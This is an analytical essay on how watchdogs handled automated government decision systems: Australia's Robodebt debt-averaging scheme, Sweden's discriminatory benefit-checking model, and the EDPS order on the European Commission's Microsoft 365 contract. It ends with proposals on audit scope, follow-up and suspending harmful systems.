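Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to look for overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme compared the earnings people reported each fortnight with annual tax office figures spread evenly over the period of employment. If someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and then lost the job, but the tax record showed employment for the whole year, the scheme would assume earnings of A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person truthfully reported nothing. People received a demand for repayment if they couldn't prove otherwise, which sometimes required payslips from six years earlier.

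The department fully automated the process in September 2016. It planned about 783,000 checks that financial year, compared with about 20,000 a year when staff did them by hand. Complaints soon followed, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on 10 January 2017, according to its *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that April (Glenn, 2017). He criticised unclear letters and poor planning, and found it unfair to make people collect old evidence that the department could have demanded from employers. One casual security guard's debt fell from A$3,777 to zero after he corrected his income details. Glenn also learned that the department had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high, and suggested that it test a large sample.

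Even so, he said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". That reassurance means little, because the complaint was that the department lacked the information it needed. He did not comment on the policy behind the scheme, or on whether averaging was lawful. Questions about its legality had appeared in a draft but not in the final report, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

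The evidence against averaging already existed. A summary of the later Royal Commission's report, which Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, released under freedom of information law, mentions three pieces of it:

- In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with it.
- An analysis that year by the Department of Human Services found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand.
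- On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn's report, a tribunal member ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the ruling was not public.

According to the Royal Commission, Glenn's office did see the 2014 advice, but was falsely told that it concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and called this corrupt conduct.

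The government used Glenn's report to defend the scheme, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The New Daily (2024) reported that averaging, which had been on hold, resumed in August 2017. The department accepted all eight of the report's recommendations, and two years after the report the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on them, which meant the department was running the scheme better even though the scheme was unlawful.

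In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, and eight days later the Federal Court declared one recipient's debt invalid in a case she had brought. The Canberra Times reported that more than A$750 million had been wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

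### What the Royal Commission said about the oversight

The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good", because it gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". Glenn had told the Commission that he chose not to comment on the law because he could not reach a clear view of it. The Commission replied that he could have sought outside legal advice, recommended that the department do so, or at least kept the doubts expressed in the draft in the report.

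The Commission is more convincing on this point. An ombudsman can't settle a legal question, but can say that it remains open without being certain of the answer. Silence was risky because readers could take it for approval. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises Glenn's report as having determined that the system was consistent with legislation.

Glenn's office had also relied on goodwill. It could have issued a formal notice, which it is an offence to ignore, but it sent requests that carried no penalty. The Australian Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* describes a bill, drafted after the Royal Commission, that would change this. Officials would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, including when the office follows up its recommendations, and investigators could search an agency's computer systems themselves,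 remotely if necessary. Parliament passed the bill in February 2025, according to The New Daily's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat* (2025).

Direct searches are the more valuable change, because they let an investigator find a document without knowing enough to ask for it. The duty to help adds less, because the public service's code of conduct already required honesty and the office had not used its existing compulsory power. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, objected that the Ombudsman still can't decide complaints. Matthew Groves, a law professor, called the bill a small and sensible step within a wider set of reforms.

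The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also asked the government to consider a body that would monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical side, fairness, bias and ease of use. Technical auditors could have recalculated a sample of the debts instead of suggesting that the department do it.

Redress came through the courts. The first settlement, reported at A$1.2 billion, was mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with about A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials knew. But courts can act only once somebody sues. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) argues that the Ombudsman was well placed to fill this gap, because the office can investigate without waiting for a dispute.

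Personal consequences have been limited. The public service commissioner found 12 breaches of conduct by Kathryn Campbell, former head of the Department of Human Services, and 13 by her successor, Renée Leon. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Wilson for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

### The Swedish social insurance agency

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used a machine learning model to choose which parents to check among those claiming benefit for staying at home with a sick child. In 2018 the Social Insurance Inspectorate, a separate government body, concluded that the model did not treat people equally. Försäkringskassan disputed the analysis and kept using the model, and the Inspectorate had no power to stop it from doing so.

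In November 2024, the news organisations Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a case in June 2025. *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, its opening letter to the agency, cites the article.

The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to resume. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped, according to its two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025).

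Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* credits both the journalists and IMY with ending the model's use. The dates support this, since the agency dropped the model after IMY opened its case and before answering IMY's questions. However, IMY's decision does not record the agency's reasons for doing so.

For parents who claim today, the result has the same effect as a ban. It is much worse for those whom the model selected in earlier years, because IMY never ruled on whether the model was lawful, so they have no official finding to support a claim for compensation. IMY could have continued the case, as the Dutch authority did when it fined the finance minister over a model that had been out of use for two years. Closing the case freed staff to work on systems still in use, which is a fair reason, but it also lets an agency avoid a ruling by switching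 a model off before the regulator decides.

A ruling would still be useful, because Försäkringskassan will have to carry out two assignments without knowing whether its last model broke the law. In its 2026 instructions, the government told the agency to review its existing risk profile for sickness benefit, and Försäkringskassan (2026) set out how it would decide whether to develop more risk profiles. The other assignment requires the agency to report how it keeps its use of AI ethical and non-discriminatory.

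### The European Commission and Microsoft 365

The EDPS's case against the European Commission concerned office software rather than AI, but it shows what a binding order can do about a vendor's product. The EDPS had earlier issued recommendations on how the EU institutions should use Microsoft's products. In May 2021 it began investigating whether the Commission was following them.

The decision came on 8 March 2024. According to the EDPS's *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), the Commission's contract did not sufficiently specify which personal data Microsoft could collect or for what purposes. The Commission had also failed to ensure proper protection for data that left Europe. The EDPS ordered it to correct these breaches and to stop the data flows to countries whose protection the EU had not recognised as adequate. It gave the Commission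 until 9 December 2024 to comply with both orders, so that the Commission could keep doing its work.

The Commission sent a compliance report that December, and several months of discussions followed. In July 2025 the EDPS accepted that the Commission had remedied the breaches, partly because of measures that the Commission and Microsoft had scheduled but not yet carried out. The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) reports that the contract now restricts what Microsoft may do with the data and lists the countries outside Europe to which Microsoft may send it. Other EU institutions that buy under the same agreement can use the new terms.

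The order bound only the Commission, but Microsoft changed its terms too. A customer as large as the Commission can get a vendor to do that, while a small town under the same order might have to change suppliers.

| Case | Finding | Response | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | April 2017: unclear letters and an unfair burden on recipients; no view on legality | Department accepted all recommendations and resumed averaging | 31 months after the report |
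| Swedish model | 2018: unequal treatment | Agency disputed it, then withdrew the model in summer 2025 | About seven years after the Inspectorate's report, eight months after the journalists' |
| Microsoft 365 | March 2024: faulty contract and unlawful transfers | Commission and Microsoft changed the contract and their procedures | 16 months after the order, 50 months after the investigation began |

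Of the three official findings, the one backed by a binding order led to the quickest correction, but it also required less. The Commission could keep its software, while ending Robodebt meant giving up a budgeted A$4.8 billion in savings. Little of that money materialised, and the scheme cost A$565 million more than it saved. In Sweden, publicity led to a correction faster than the binding order did elsewhere, though the Swedish agency may have had less at stake.

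### How findings fail to change anything

Audits often come too late. IMY opened its case seven years after the Swedish Inspectorate's warning, although the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt within months of its full launch. One remedy is to report serious faults before the audit ends, as the Dutch justice inspectorate did with OxRec. The probation service then fixed the worst error within months, but did not suspend the tool until the final report came out. Another remedy would be to require regulators that can give orders to decide within a set period, perhaps three months, whether to act on another watchdog's finding. The Swedish case suggests that such a rule is needed, but does not show how well it would work.

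Narrow audit scope did the most damage in Australia. An auditor should always ask whether the system is lawful and recalculate a random sample of its decisions. If 95% of averaged debts differed from the correct amount, a sample of 50 would contain about 47 incorrect debts, too many to dismiss as bad luck. Averaging sometimes favoured the recipient, so the auditor would also have to report the direction and size of the errors.

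When agencies accept recommendations and then neglect them, the usual remedy is a public list on which the auditor, not the agency, marks each one as done. The GAO keeps such a list, and in recent years agencies have carried out roughly 70% to 77% of its recommendations within four years. It is unclear how much of this is due to the list. Follow-up also has to check whether the harm has stopped. The Australian follow-up of 2019 measured progress on eight recommendations, none of which would have ended averaging. The Ombudsman would have learned more from a new sample of debts. If an agency still does not act, the auditor needs to be able to go further, as the EDPS did when it moved from recommendations to orders.

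Officials can also treat a clean report as an approval that the auditor never gave. A British chief superintendent, for example, welcomed the ICO's rating of his force's facial recognition as assurance about more than the auditors had checked. The EDPS guarded against this by stating that closing the Microsoft case did not confirm the Commission's compliance with rules the EDPS had not examined. Such a notice helps, but ministers used Glenn's report as a defence even though it had a section on its scope. The auditor should therefore publicly correct anyone who overstates a finding, within days, and reopen the audit if the agency turns out to have withheld evidence.

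### When to suspend a system at once

A data protection authority in the EU can impose a temporary ban without waiting for a final decision. In April 2021, Portugal's authority gave the national statistics institute 12 hours to stop sending census data to the United States through Cloudflare, an internet services company. The institute stopped using Cloudflare, and the census continued. Enforcement under the AI Act is slower because a market surveillance authority that finds a breach normally gives the vendor or agency up to 15 working days to correct it before imposing a ban.

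Speed matters most when a system handles many cases. At the rate the Australian department had planned, each week of delay meant about 15,000 more checks. But the harm of stopping a system depends on what it does. Suppose a benefits office's software freezes 500 payments a week on suspicion of fraud, and an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a fault makes half of those freezes wrong. Leaving the software on would cause an expected 75 wrongful freezes a week. Stopping the freezes would let some false claims through, but the office could try to recover that money later. But if the software also pays 50,000 people a week, shutting all of it down would hurt far more people than the fault would.

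The auditor should therefore be able to suspend one function and leave the rest running. For Robodebt, that would have meant stopping debts calculated by income averaging while the department kept asking people about discrepancies. The department had paused the scheme in January 2017, so a suspension was feasible.

An immediate suspension seems justified when there is credible evidence of serious harm that is hard to undo, and people can still get the service without the suspended function. Proof shouldn't be required, since it may take months, but the suspension should lapse after a few weeks unless a court or the authority's final decision extends it. Where no fallback exists, a short deadline is safer, as in the Microsoft case. Agencies should have to prepare a fallback before launch, because otherwise they could use their failure to prepare one as an argument against suspension.

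An agency that switches off a system during an investigation should still have to keep the model and its records, inform the people the system affected, and notify the auditor before using the system or a successor. An auditor short of staff could then close the case and reopen it if the agency starts using the model again.
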